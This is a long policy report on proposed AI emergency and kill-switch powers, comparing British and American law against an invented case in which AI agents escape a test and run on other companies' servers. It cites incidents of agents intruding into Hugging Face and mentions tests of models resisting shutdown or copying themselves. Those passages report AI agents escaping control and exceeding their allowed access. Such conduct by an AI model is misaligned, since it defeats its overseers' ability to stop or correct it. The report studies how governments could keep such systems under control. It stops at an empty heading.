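# Proposals for dedicated AI emergency powers alongside or in place of general emergency law

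## What an AI emergency statute is and what law already exists

An AI emergency statute gives a government emergency powers specifically over artificial intelligence systems, the companies that develop them or the data centres that run them. The central power in most drafts is the emergency order, a binding instruction to restrict, slow or shut down a system. Perez (2026) finds in *The Law of Stop* that the US Congress has enacted no regime for stopping AI systems. The main bill that would create one, the AI Kill Switch Act, was still in a House committee in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Until such a law passes, a government facing an AI crisis has to use older law. Much of that is general emergency law, which lawyers also call all-hazards law. It gives a government temporary extra powers in a serious emergency,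 whatever its cause.

Emergency law exists because getting legal authority to act ordinarily takes time. An official who wants to close a business, seize property or forbid an activity normally needs a statute that already permits it, and often a court order as well. If no statute applies, the legislature has to pass one. An emergency statute lets the executive act at once and postpones most of the debate. The measures expire unless someone renews them, and the legislature and the courts review them while they are in force or afterwards.

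### The parts of an emergency statute

An AI emergency statute has to specify what triggers it, who makes the decisions, what they can order, what information they can obtain, what the penalties are, how the use of the powers is reviewed, when the powers expire and what compensation is paid. Britain's general emergency law, the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, is a useful example.

The trigger is the event or finding that must exist before anyone may lawfully use the powers. The British Act requires an "emergency", defined as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security. Because a threat is enough, ministers need not wait for the damage. Damage to human welfare covers only loss of life, illness or injury, homelessness, damage to property, and disruption of supplies such as money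 and energy, of communications, of transport or of health services. The emergency must also have occurred, be occurring or be about to occur; the new measure must be necessary to prevent, control or mitigate it; and the need must be urgent.

The monarch normally makes emergency regulations by Order in Council, on ministers' advice. If arranging an Order would cause serious delay, a senior minister can make them alone. The regulations can do anything that an Act of Parliament could do, including confiscating or destroying property, prohibiting activities and letting officials give directions, even orally. They are subject to comparatively few limits. Their effect must be proportionate to the emergency, and they may not conscript anyone, ban strikes or amend the Human Rights Act.

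The emergency-powers part of the Act has no specific clause on information, so ministers would have to write one into the regulations. This gap matters more for AI than for a flood, because anyone can see a flood, while the record of what an AI system did may exist only in a company's logs. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) therefore pairs emergency containment with an "intelligence-gathering" authority, under which a government agency could obtain extensive access to a model while investigating the cause of an incident.

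Breaching regulations made under the British Act carries at most three months in prison and a fine on the scale that magistrates' courts use, a penalty better suited to individuals than to large companies. The regulations lapse seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them. Even with approval they expire after 30 days, although ministers may then make new ones. Ministers may provide for confiscation of property "with or without" compensation. American law is stricter because the Constitution requires the government to pay for a taking, which is a seizure of property or a restriction severe enough to equal one. If an American statute doesn't address compensation, the courts decide what the government owes.

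### How it differs from ordinary AI regulation

Ordinary AI regulation imposes duties that apply whether or not there is a crisis. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025, is one example. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), it requires developers of large models to publish frameworks for managing safety incidents and assessing catastrophic risk, and to report critical incidents to the state. The law defines an incident as catastrophic if it kills at least 50 people, involves a chemical or biological weapon, or causes losses above $1 billion through theft or damage. CalMatters calls the law "a requirement for transparency rather than regulatory control". An official who received an alarming report would gain no new power under the law to intervene. The Future Society, a policy organisation that works on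 AI emergency preparedness, also distinguishes reporting an incident from responding to it.

The EU AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk AI systems through a "stop" button or something similar. Perez objects that legislators rarely specify design rules like this one closely enough to settle who may stop the system, when, and who is responsible if nobody acts in time.

Drafters of AI emergency statutes tend to include some ordinary regulation, because an emergency order is useless if the company cannot carry it out. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain at all times the technical ability "to throttle, suspend, or shut them down" (Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The bill's emergency power would build on that requirement.

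### Adding to general law or replacing it

A legislature can write an AI emergency statute to supplement general emergency law or to replace it in AI emergencies. A supplementary statute adds a power and leaves existing ones in force. Under a replacement statute, ministers responding to an AI emergency could use only the powers it grants, not those in the general Act.

Most proposals would add to general emergency law rather than replace it. In Britain, *Alex Sobel's amendment* proposes a new clause for a bill on network security. Regulations under the clause could give the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of data centres or of AI systems in them. The clause would not change the Civil Contingencies Act. Computer Weekly reported that the government had not endorsed it. The bill had reached report stage in the House of Commons in May 2026, according to POST, Parliament's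 science and technology research office. California's administration proposed a similar addition in November 2026. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a new state power to halt a model immediately, pending judicial review, which would require legislation. Published accounts of the AI Kill Switch Act also describe a new power for the Department of Homeland Security and mention no repeal of existing powers.

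China has instead brought AI into its general emergency system. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that Chinese authorities class AI security incidents alongside natural and national disasters. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued a guide on emergency response for generative AI services.

Replacing existing laws with an AI emergency statute would leave no fallback if the facts did not fit the new statute's trigger, which is a good reason for a cautious drafter to supplement them instead. But if the existing laws remain available, a government that finds the new statute's safeguards inconvenient can use another law. In June 2026 the American government used an export-control directive to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, which led the company to withdraw them from everyone. A supplementary statute would not by itself have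 prevented this use of export-control law.

### Three complaints about general emergency law

Advocates of a dedicated statute complain that general emergency law is uncertain, slow and narrow. They are predicting how particular statutes would perform in a kind of crisis that the drafters mostly did not have in mind, and their claims still need to be tested against the statutory text and actual events.

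Uncertainty means that officials cannot tell whether an old power applies to a new kind of company. Lieu appealed to this worry when he argued that the federal government should have "the clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models", as quoted in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). American state governments may have a similar problem. *In Event of an (AI) Emergency*, a law article on state constitutions, observes that governors in many states lost some of the legal and social basis for sweeping action during the Covid pandemic, while many legislatures gained authority.

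In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, made the stronger claim in September 2025 that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis", according to *Preparing for AI Emergencies* by Nathan Gevao of the law firm Burges Salmon. TIME reports that the think tank wants new powers, including powers to compel technology companies to share information and to restrict public access to their models in an emergency. Taken literally, the claim is hard to reconcile with an Act under which ministers can do whatever Parliament could. Ministers may even treat a new measure as necessary when they cannot find out, without risking serious delay, whether existing legislation would be enough. But the Act has no similar provision for doubt about whether its trigger has been met, so ministers would have to decide at the time whether a misbehaving AI system "threatens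 serious damage" before it has damaged anything.

The complaint about slowness is partly about the time it takes to draft orders. Chatham House, writing about international agreements on AI, advises governments to prepare texts in advance because decision-makers in a crisis "should not negotiate from scratch", and the same advice applies to emergency orders. But much of the delay in an AI crisis may have nothing to do with law. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By Perez's account, OpenAI took four days to trace the intrusion to its own agents. During those four days, no official would have known which company to issue an order to. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, told Reason that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use a kill-switch law immediately against such intrusions.

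An emergency law can be too narrow in what triggers it or in the powers it grants. The American Defense Production Act grants narrow powers. According to the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, its first title lets the president give certain production and supply contracts priority over others, its third offers loans and subsidies to expand production, and its seventh covers matters such as voluntary agreements between companies. These are mostly tools for getting things made, so a government that wants something switched off has to argue that one of them covers that. The British Act grants very broad powers, so only its trigger can be criticized as too narrow.

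### Where a hosted model can be stopped

Training an AI model produces model weights, the numbers that make up the model, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run it. The developer of a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, often keeps the weights to itself and sells access. It loads copies onto specialised chips in data centres, which may belong to a cloud provider that rents out computing power. A customer sends a request through an account or a connected program, the model runs in the data centre, and the service returns its answer. The customer never holds the model, which is why, as an interviewee told TechTarget, a business can no longer simply shut down a system that misbehaves.

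An agent adds a loop to this arrangement. A program sends the model a goal, and the model returns an action, such as running code. The program carries out the action and sends back the result, and the model returns the next action. The program and the model can be on different machines, in different countries, controlled by different companies.

| Place | Who can act there | What stops | What may continue |
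|---|---|---|---|
| User account | The developer | One account's use of the model | Use through any other account |
| Developer's service | The developer | All use of the hosted model, or selected functions | Code that an agent has already started elsewhere; any copied weights |
| Cloud provider | The company that rents out the machines | Whatever runs on the machines it cuts off | The same model or agent on another provider's machines |
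| Data centre | The operator of the building | Everything in the building, including unrelated customers' services | Copies in other buildings |

The developer has the most precise control over a model. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists the abilities that the American bill would require the developer to maintain: refusing new requests, restricting users, blocking suspicious accounts, reducing computing power, disabling single capabilities and shutting the model down completely. The developer might also have to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. Intervening at a data centre is much less precise, but Sobel's clause would cover data centres too, presumably for cases in which more precise measures fail.

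Perez warns that stopping AI activity at one point may leave it running elsewhere. If an agent still relies on the developer's model for every step, shutting down the model cuts off its instructions. If the agent has copied the weights to another server, the developer can no longer shut it down, and someone has to act against that server. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, in an Arabic article titled *California Moves to Wrest the AI Stop Button from Companies*, reports that the Californian proposal would have developers prepare containment plans with their cloud providers and test whether a model can resist shutdown or copy its components to other servers. The state's report acknowledges that models already running on independent servers are hard to disable.

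### The test scenario

This report uses an invented case, the test scenario, to compare statutes and bills on the same facts. An American developer earns $1 billion a month from one model. It reports that agents running on the model have left a test environment and are active on the servers of two other cloud firms, one of them in England. Nobody has died, nobody has measured any loss, and only the developer has the evidence.

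This example is deliberately difficult. It is a possible loss of control, meaning that an AI system acts outside its operators' instructions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it, but it would not meet a trigger based on deaths or financial losses. The agents also came from a test, and some drafters exclude conduct during structured safety testing from the trigger. Broadband Breakfast notes that the AI Kill Switch Act has such an exclusion, and lawyers could argue over whether the test ended when the agents left it. The server in England involves a second government, which may be able to give orders to the English cloud firm but have much less power over the developer.

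A company with revenue of a billion dollars a month takes in about $33 million a day, more than the $20 million a day that the American bill would charge for defying an emergency order. If the company weighed only the fine against its sales, it could afford to refuse. A week's complete shutdown would cost it roughly $230 million in revenue, and it might try to recover some of that from the government.

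Getting evidence is perhaps the hardest part. Officials would depend on the developer to learn how many agents there were, what they were doing, and whether they had copied the weights, and they would need this information to judge which ways of stopping the agents would work. The scenario also assumes that the developer reports the incident, which it might not do. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and suggests that legal uncertainty about the EU's reporting duty may be part of the reason.

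## What British emergency law could do to an AI developer

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 would probably let ministers order the English cloud firm in the test scenario to cut off the agents, but it would give them little power over the American developer. Whether ministers could give the cloud firm that order depends mostly on whether agents that have so far harmed nobody threaten "serious damage" of a kind that the Act lists.

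| Step in the Act | Applied to the test scenario | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of serious damage to human welfare | Depends on what the English firm's servers run | Arguable |
| War or terrorism | No armed conflict, and no political or similar cause | No |
| Place of the event | The event may be inside or outside the UK | Clear: yes |
| Necessity | Depends on whether the cloud firm would act without an order | Arguable |
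| Urgency | The agents are active now | Clear: yes |
| An order to the English cloud firm | Regulations can do anything an Act could do | Clear: yes, if the conditions above hold |
| An order to the American developer | Possibly valid, but very hard to enforce | Arguable |
| A penalty that would deter the developer | Minor criminal offences only, tried in British courts | No |
| Measures lasting more than 30 days | New regulations and new votes in Parliament | Clear: yes |

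### Whether the agents threaten serious damage

The Act counts only the harms on its list as damage to human welfare. The list includes neither financial loss nor loss of control over software, so a minister would have to connect the agents to a harm that is listed. That would be easy if the English firm's servers ran hospital records or card payments, because the list includes disruption of health services and of the supply of money, but hard if they mostly hosted online shops. The connection can be loose, because the situation need only be one that "may cause" a listed harm. However, the threatened damage must also be serious, and the Act does not define "serious".

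A minister might also cite damage to property. In English law, the Criminal Damage Act 1971 treats a change to a computer's contents as damage to the computer only if the change impairs the machine's physical condition. That rule does not govern emergency regulations, so a court could interpret damage more broadly for them, but a minister who relied on corrupted files alone would be taking a risk.

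AI agents escaping from a test would not count as terrorism under the Act unless someone was directing them for a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. The Act uses the definition in the Terrorism Act 2000, which generally requires such a cause and the aim of influencing a government or intimidating the public.

Other features of the Act favour the minister. It has no exclusion for testing, so it doesn't matter that the agents came from a safety test. A threat of damage is also enough, even if the damage is still some way off.

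The minister only has to be "satisfied" that the conditions hold. A judge reviewing the decision would normally ask whether a reasonable minister could have reached it, not decide again whether there was an emergency. The regulations must begin with a statement that describes the emergency and declares the measures appropriate, proportionate and compatible with human rights. In the test scenario, the minister would have only the developer's account on which to base that statement. A report from the developer that it had lost control of its agents would be fair evidence of a threat, but if it described a test failure that it had already contained, officials would have no other evidence to check that against.

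### Necessity when the cloud firm is willing to help

Existing legislation rarely stops ministers from showing that a measure is necessary, because they may duplicate a power they already have if that power "might be insufficiently effective". Voluntary cooperation is a bigger obstacle. The English cloud firm is the victim of an intrusion and has every reason to remove the agents itself, and if it offers to do so, an order looks unnecessary.

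Ministers would have a better case for emergency regulations if the firm refused, or if it wanted legal protection before disconnecting machines that other customers were paying for. Emergency regulations can set aside or modify other legislation, and could presumably also protect the firm from breach-of-contract claims.

### What ministers could order, and from whom

Once the conditions hold, ministers could order the English firm to disconnect particular machines, preserve its logs and give officials copies. They could also have officials seize the machines. More broadly, they could forbid British businesses to use the developer's model, or make internet providers block it, but proportionality limits these wider measures. When agents are active at one English cloud firm and nobody has measured any loss, ministers could easily defend disconnecting the affected servers but would find it much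 harder to defend blocking a model that many British firms use.

It is less clear whether ministers could give orders to the American developer. Parliament can make law about conduct abroad, and emergency regulations can contain anything that an Act of Parliament could, so a minister could argue that an order to a company in California was valid. But other provisions suggest a narrower reach, because the regulations must specify the parts or regions of the United Kingdom to which they relate, and the only areas beyond the coast that the Act mentions are the territorial sea, British fishing waters and the continental shelf.

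Even a valid order would be hard to enforce. British officials cannot enter an American data centre, and a British court could enforce the order only if the developer had an office, an employee or property within its jurisdiction. If the agents rely on the developer's hosted model for each step, ministers could remove them from the English servers, but only the company or the American government could cut off their access to the model.

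The Act caps fines for disobedience at "level 5" on the magistrates' scale. Since 2015 that level has had no upper limit in England and Wales, but it is still £5,000 in Scotland. An English court could impose a substantial fine on the cloud firm, but probably only months after the event. The cap covers criminal offences, so a minister might try to add a daily civil penalty, which the Act neither mentions nor forbids. A court might well see that as a way around the cap. Seizing the machines would be faster and would not need the firm's cooperation, but it only works on machines in Britain.

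The time limits are strict but workable. Suppose a minister makes regulations on 1 August, during Parliament's summer recess. Both Houses would have to meet by 5 August. If the minister laid the regulations before them that day, the regulations would lapse at the end of 11 August unless both Houses approved them. Even with approval, they would lapse at the end of 30 August. The Houses could also amend them or end them early. If investigators were still searching servers for copies of the agents in September, ministers would need new regulations and new votes. Anything officials had already done under the old regulations, such as deleting copied weights, would remain lawful.

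Some of the law's procedures are poorly suited to a cyber incident. Ministers would have to appoint a coordinator for each affected region, which makes more sense for a flood than for an intrusion into computer networks. They would also have to consult the devolved governments if the regulations covered Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland, though they could skip this if time was short.

### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's report

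The Centre for Long-Term Resilience published its report in late September 2025, when the government was expected to introduce an AI bill. The report's author, Tommy Shaffer Shane, adapted Britain's approach to biological security for AI security incidents, such as misuse by malicious actors or disruption of critical infrastructure. The Centre calls the result a preparedness framework, and Gevao summarises its four objectives.

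The first, anticipation, means that the government should secure access to information about threats from frontier AI so that it can assess risks and plan for scenarios. Under prevention, government and industry should manage known threats in proportion to the risk. Preparation means regularly testing how the whole of society would respond, with the leading AI companies taking part. For response, the government should have strong legal powers to direct AI companies to act quickly during an acute incident.

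TIME counts 34 proposals. Besides the emergency powers over information and access to models, they include a power to direct AI companies in a crisis. Companies would also have to report serious incidents, and the government would publish a national AI security strategy. Shaffer Shane told TIME that the plan assumes Britain will not prevent the release of dangerous models, and that it prepares for a world with "more dangerous models more widely deployed than you would ideally want".

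The report finds that the government lacks the powers it needs, but its author made a weaker claim to TIME. He said that relying on legislation 20 or 50 years old was "not necessarily going to be the best approach", and that officials might pull levers and find them attached to nothing. Neither TIME nor Gevao mentions an analysis of particular Acts behind the finding. The finding is best read as a policy judgement about readiness, and the text of the Civil Contingencies Act supports only part of it.

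### Power, certainty, reach or preparation

Ministers could lawfully shut down a machine in Britain in any emergency that met the Act's definition, so the finding is wrong about that power. But the Act leaves a gap in powers over information. Ministers can require disclosure only after they are satisfied that an emergency exists, and in the test scenario they need the developer's evidence to reach that conclusion. An AI statute could let officials demand logs on reasonable suspicion, before anyone declared an emergency. The Centre's request for a power to obtain information is the best supported of its proposals.

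When Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed a kill-switch amendment in September 2026, he complained that the government's powers were unclear. According to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026), he said that the government "currently lack clear statutory power to direct an emergency shutdown". Under Part 2, lawyers could spend hours arguing over whether the agents threatened a hospital or only online shops. A statute that named loss of control as a trigger would settle the argument in advance.

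The government rejected the amendment for a different reason. A spokesperson told LBC that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. This objection is about the reach of British law, so it applies as much to a new statute as to the old one. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026, in UnHerd) points out that Britain has no developer of general-purpose models and depends on American and Chinese ones. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* goes further, arguing that a kill switch can work only with international agreement on when and how to use it. That claim is too strong for the test scenario, in which a purely British order would still clear the English servers.

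The British government could also reach a foreign company indirectly. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) describes amendments of August 2026 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Sobel also wants to amend. They would let a minister order data centres, hospitals, energy companies and other essential services, on national security grounds, to stop buying from a supplier, restrict the use of its products or disable products already installed. The supplier's location would not matter because the order would go to its British customers. Ministers adapted the idea from the powers they used against equipment made by Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, in Britain's 5G networks. Applied to AI, such a power could protect essential services from a model, but it would not stop agents already running on a server abroad.

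In October the government went further with a new clause that, according to Smith, who is critical of the move, would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests of their models and punish those that refused. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes what appears to be the same amendment more mildly, as a way to learn how AI cyber incidents happen, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. Such a power would at least give officials a legal basis for asking the developer for its evidence, though its force would depend on how much the developer wanted to keep selling in Britain.

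The remaining gap is preparation. In a Commons debate in June 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026), Sobel said that Britain lacked "the sovereign capability to pull the plug" on its data centres. Even with the legal power to do so, someone would have to know which machines to disconnect, whom to call at the cloud firm and which hospitals would lose their records. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) proposes working out such questions from an imagined case in which an unreleased model copies itself to rented servers. Planners ask who would detect it, which agency would be responsible and what legal powers the response would require. The British government could use its existing National Capabilities Assessment for this, since it tests how well the whole of government could respond to a crisis.

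British history suggests that powers and plans depend on each other. The War Book of 1939 set out what each department should do if war came. Mason argues in *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State* that officials could not have written it or carried it out without existing emergency powers and earlier War Books going back to 1911. An AI statute without plans would leave officials with the loose levers that Shaffer Shane described. Plans would help even under the present Act, since officials could draft regulations for an AI incident now and keep them ready for a minister to sign.

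Of the four gaps, reach and preparation matter most in the test scenario, and a new shutdown power would do little to close either. Uncertainty about the trigger is a smaller problem. The lack of any power to demand evidence before an emergency is a defect in the law itself and could leave ministers unable to use the rest of Part 2.

### Whether reforming the general Act would be enough

The government must review the emergency planning regulations made under Part 1 of the Act every five years, and it has used earlier reviews to look at the whole Act. The 2022 review left Part 2's conditions for making emergency regulations, and its limits on them, as Parliament passed them. The next review is due in 2027. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026), which invited views between July and October 2026, describes the Act as a robust framework and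 asks for clear evidence to support any change.

The document's account of Part 2 partly supports the advocates of an AI statute. Ministers have never used the Part 2 powers, not even during Covid, and the Cabinet Office tells planners at every level not to assume that they will be available, which makes it harder for officials to build an AI response plan around them. The government typically relies on emergency laws for particular sectors, such as energy and water. The Cabinet Office's reasons are that these laws have already been scrutinised to make sure they are proportionate, and that the people who have to use or obey them know them beforehand. Both reasons apply to AI, but it is not covered in the three questions on emergency powers, which are about whether the "triple lock" conditions for using Part 2 are still appropriate, how the powers should work in the devolved nations, and whether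 respondents have anything to add.

The review also has to respond to the Covid-19 Inquiry's recommendation that the government consider using Part 2 as an interim framework in the first stage of a serious emergency, until Parliament passes a more specific law with suitable safeguards. For AI, this would mean acting under the general Act for the first few weeks and legislating during the crisis. Parliament would not have to predict what an AI emergency will look like. But in those first weeks, when ministers knew least about the emergency, they would still have to show that it met the Act's existing trigger.

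Without a new Act, ministers could add cloud computing to the services whose disruption counts as damage to human welfare, provided both Houses approved a draft order first. That would remove most of the doubt about the English servers if the agents threatened to disrupt them. It would not cover agents that copied themselves without disrupting anything, because the power to amend the list extends only to the disruption of a supply, system, facility or service.

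A second order could add data-centre operators, and perhaps developers, to the Act's list of "responders", the bodies with duties to prepare for emergencies. The list already includes police forces, councils, utilities and transport operators. Ministers can make regulations requiring responders to give each other information connected with their emergency functions, and the High Court can enforce this duty without the cap on fines that applies in Part 2. No minister has to declare an emergency first. This comes close to the information power the Centre wants, at least for companies with operations in Britain, although the information would go to other responders, such as the police, and not automatically to ministers.

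Parliament would have to pass an Act to raise the penalties in Part 2 or to give ministers a direct power to demand evidence before an emergency. The promised AI bill had still not appeared by September 2026, according to Mondaq. That month, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks.

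Widening the general Act would also risk giving ministers its full range of powers too easily. If disruption of cloud computing counted as damage to human welfare, a serious outage caused by a faulty software update could qualify as an emergency. A dedicated AI statute could use a broader trigger more safely, because it could limit ministers to a few specified orders against AI systems and the machines that run them.

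## What American emergency law could do to an AI developer

No American emergency statute clearly lets the president order a domestic AI developer to stop running its model for American customers. The president has only the powers that the Constitution or Congress has granted, which include nothing like British ministers' broad power to make emergency regulations. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without a statute authorizing it. Five federal laws are the most likely sources of power over a developer, and export-control law comes closest to working in the test scenario.

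| Law | Trigger | What it permits | Main obstacle | Could it stop the developer in the test scenario? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act | The president declares a national emergency | Use of powers in other statutes | It contains no power over companies | No |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | A declared emergency over a threat largely from abroad | Banning dealings in which a foreigner has an interest | The developer and the source of the threat are American | Doubtful, and at most for foreign customers |
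| Defense Production Act | The president finds an order necessary for national defence | Putting government orders first; directing how goods and services are distributed | Congress wrote it to obtain production | Doubtful |
| Stafford Act | The president finds that states need federal help | Federal money, staff and equipment | It contains no power to order a company to stop | No |
| Export-control law | The Commerce Department restricts an item, a user or a use | Requiring a licence for exports and for sharing with foreigners | It does not cover Americans' use at home | Arguable for foreign customers, no for American ones |

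### An early survey of the options

Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues surveyed most of these laws in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024), written for the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. They asked whether the government could track and license AI chips and the training and release of frontier models without a new statute. Their short answer was "no", and they thought a robust system would almost certainly need new legislation.

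The memorandum's long answer ranked existing laws by how relevant and realistic each was. The Defense Production Act came first, followed by export controls, emergency powers and conditions on federal funding. Copyright, antitrust and the laws on biological and chemical weapons came near the bottom. The memorandum deliberately included unlikely options. It did not estimate how likely any use was to survive in court, because that would depend on the details.

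A ranking of powers for licensing is only a rough guide to their use in an emergency. A licensing system can take months to set up, whereas an emergency order may have to stop one system within hours. Conditions on federal contracts ranked fourth, but they would do nothing about agents that have already escaped control. Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 is the only power in the survey that is expressly about shutting equipment down, and Bullock and colleagues thought the government was unlikely to use it.

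### What declaring an emergency unlocks

The president can use section 606(c) after proclaiming a national emergency, normally under the National Emergencies Act of 1976. That Act doesn't define an emergency, so a president could declare one over the escaped agents the same day. The president must name the statutory powers to be used and publish the proclamation. The emergency lapses after a year unless the president issues a renewal notice. Congress can end it sooner by resolution, but the president can veto that resolution.

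An emergency declaration gives the president access to well over 100 powers in other statutes, but it does not stop anything by itself. Most of those powers have nothing to do with computers. Bullock and colleagues describe section 606(c) as allowing the government to seize or shut down electronic "devices", possibly including servers. That reading is a stretch. The section lets the president close radio stations, but it covers other devices only if they emit electromagnetic radiation and are "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Servers emit some radiation, but they are not used for navigation. Congress added the clause about devices in 1951, when it feared that enemy bombers could steer by American transmitters.

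### The economic powers act

Presidents have used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 far more than any other emergency power. Bullock and colleagues cite a 2021 count in which it was the sole or main statute behind 65 of 71 declared emergencies. The act lets the president investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions that involve a foreign country or national. A wilful violation can bring 20 years in prison.

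The threat must come "in whole or in substantial part" from outside the United States. In the test scenario, it came from an American company's own test. Some of the agents are now on an English server, but the model directing them may still be in an American data centre. A government lawyer could argue that the threat was foreign much more easily if a foreign state had taken control of the agents.

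The order must also concern something in which a foreigner has an interest. The developer's sales to foreign customers meet that condition, but its sales to Americans do not unless the government argues that foreign shareholders have an interest in everything the company does.

The Act also exempts personal communications and "informational materials". Bullock and colleagues thought it unclear whether the exemptions would cover model weights sent abroad. In 2020 the first Trump administration used the Act to try to shut the Chinese-owned video app TikTok out of the American market. Federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia blocked the restrictions, largely because the videos users exchanged were informational materials. A developer whose product is text could make the same argument.

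Congress eventually passed a dedicated statute on apps controlled by foreign adversaries, which named TikTok, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. This precedent helps advocates of an AI statute, since the specific law survived where the general one had failed. But President Trump then repeatedly put off enforcing the new law, which shows that a dedicated statute can go unenforced even after the Court upholds it.

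In February 2026, in the main ruling on the Act since the memorandum, the Supreme Court struck down the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs, holding that a power to "regulate" imports did not include a power to tax them. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, an analysis for the national-security law site Lawfare, Rozenshtein (2026) treats the ruling as an application of the major questions doctrine, under which courts are sceptical when the executive claims vast authority from ambiguous text.

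A ban on selling an AI service to foreigners would have a stronger legal basis than the tariffs did, because the Act expressly allows the president to "prohibit" transactions. But after the ruling, using a weak foreign connection to justify shutting down an American company's domestic business would be riskier.

### Export controls

Export-control law needs no declared emergency, and officials can use it very quickly. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the system, can tell a company by letter that a particular export now needs a licence. It sent Nvidia such a letter on 26 August 2022 about chips for China and Russia. The requirement took effect immediately, so the complaint that existing law is too slow doesn't apply to this power.

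Bullock and colleagues explain that "export" can include even showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States. The term still fits a hosted model poorly, because customers receive the model's answers but not its weights. The Bureau has previously advised that letting a foreign customer run software on the provider's machines is not an export of that software.

Bullock and colleagues point to a rule that might get around this. It requires Americans to have a licence to "support" certain activities, and giving somebody access to a model might count as support. But the listed activities include making missiles or chemical weapons and helping the military intelligence services of certain countries. Agents active on cloud servers for no known purpose don't fit any of the activities on the list.

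The Bureau could instead restrict the model itself. In January 2020 it put a narrow type of AI software for analysing geospatial images on its control list. In January 2025 it added the weights of the most advanced closed models, but in May the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule.

Software that a developer has already published is generally exempt from export controls. A rule that prevented a developer from publishing weights would raise a First Amendment problem, since courts in the 1990s struck down export rules on publishing encryption software as unconstitutional restraints on speech. Bullock and colleagues think the government might have a stronger case with weights, because they instruct a computer and humans can't read them. The First Amendment objection is weaker still for the developer in the test scenario, which does not publish its weights.

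A larger obstacle is that export controls do not apply to an American using the model in America. The government could try to make the developer cut off its foreign users, including anything connecting from the English server, but the agents at the second cloud firm could keep running if that firm were American. An order about foreigners can still lead a developer to withdraw a model from everyone, as Anthropic did in June 2026. The developer could restore service to Americans, though, once it could reliably check who its users were.

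### The Stafford Act

The Stafford Act is the basis of most federal disaster aid. The president can declare an emergency under it, usually at a governor's request, when states need federal help to save lives, protect property or avert a catastrophe. The escaped agents might justify a declaration if they threatened a hospital or a water system. The declaration would release money, staff and equipment. Federal specialists could help the hospital clean its servers, but the declaration would give them no authority over the developer.

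The Stafford Act has an indirect use, because the Defense Production Act's definition of "national defense" includes emergency preparedness under the Stafford Act. The hazards covered include "an accidental or man-caused event". Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a policy brief for the Mercatus Center, reads accidental events as those with tangible effects, such as industrial accidents. On that reading, AI agents that have damaged nothing would not count. A president could avoid this argument by relying on critical infrastructure protection, which is also part of the definition of "national defense" and covers computer networks whose loss would badly harm the country.

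### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to supply the Korean War. The government routinely uses Title I of the act to put its own orders first. Title I also lets the government require a company to accept an order, and lets it "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the president thinks necessary for national defence.

A lawyer who wanted to stop a model would try the allocation power. Bullock and colleagues describe two ways the government could use Title I against a developer. It could allocate scarce chips only to companies that met its safety requirements, or it could order a company that didn't meet them to put other work ahead of frontier models. They call this an "unprecedentedly aggressive" use and think it unlikely.

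There is little precedent for the allocation power, and accounts of it conflict. Bullock and colleagues, citing a government report on 2019, write that no one has used it since the end of the Cold War. Rozenshtein writes that the Trump and Biden administrations both used it during the Covid pandemic to redirect medical supplies. He is right at least about the Trump administration, since the Federal Emergency Management Agency used an allocation order in April 2020 to stop companies from exporting certain masks and gloves without its approval. The government has therefore used Title I to forbid something, but it did so to keep a scarce product for Americans, whereas a shutdown would make the product unavailable to everyone.

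According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the Defense Production Act requires the president to find that a material is "scarce and critical" and essential to national defence. He must also find that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without real hardship in the civilian market. A government that wanted to switch off a dangerous model would be arguing nearly the opposite, that the model is too dangerous to use.

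The original Act also had a title on requisitioning property, which would have been more useful against a data centre. Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

### The threat against Anthropic

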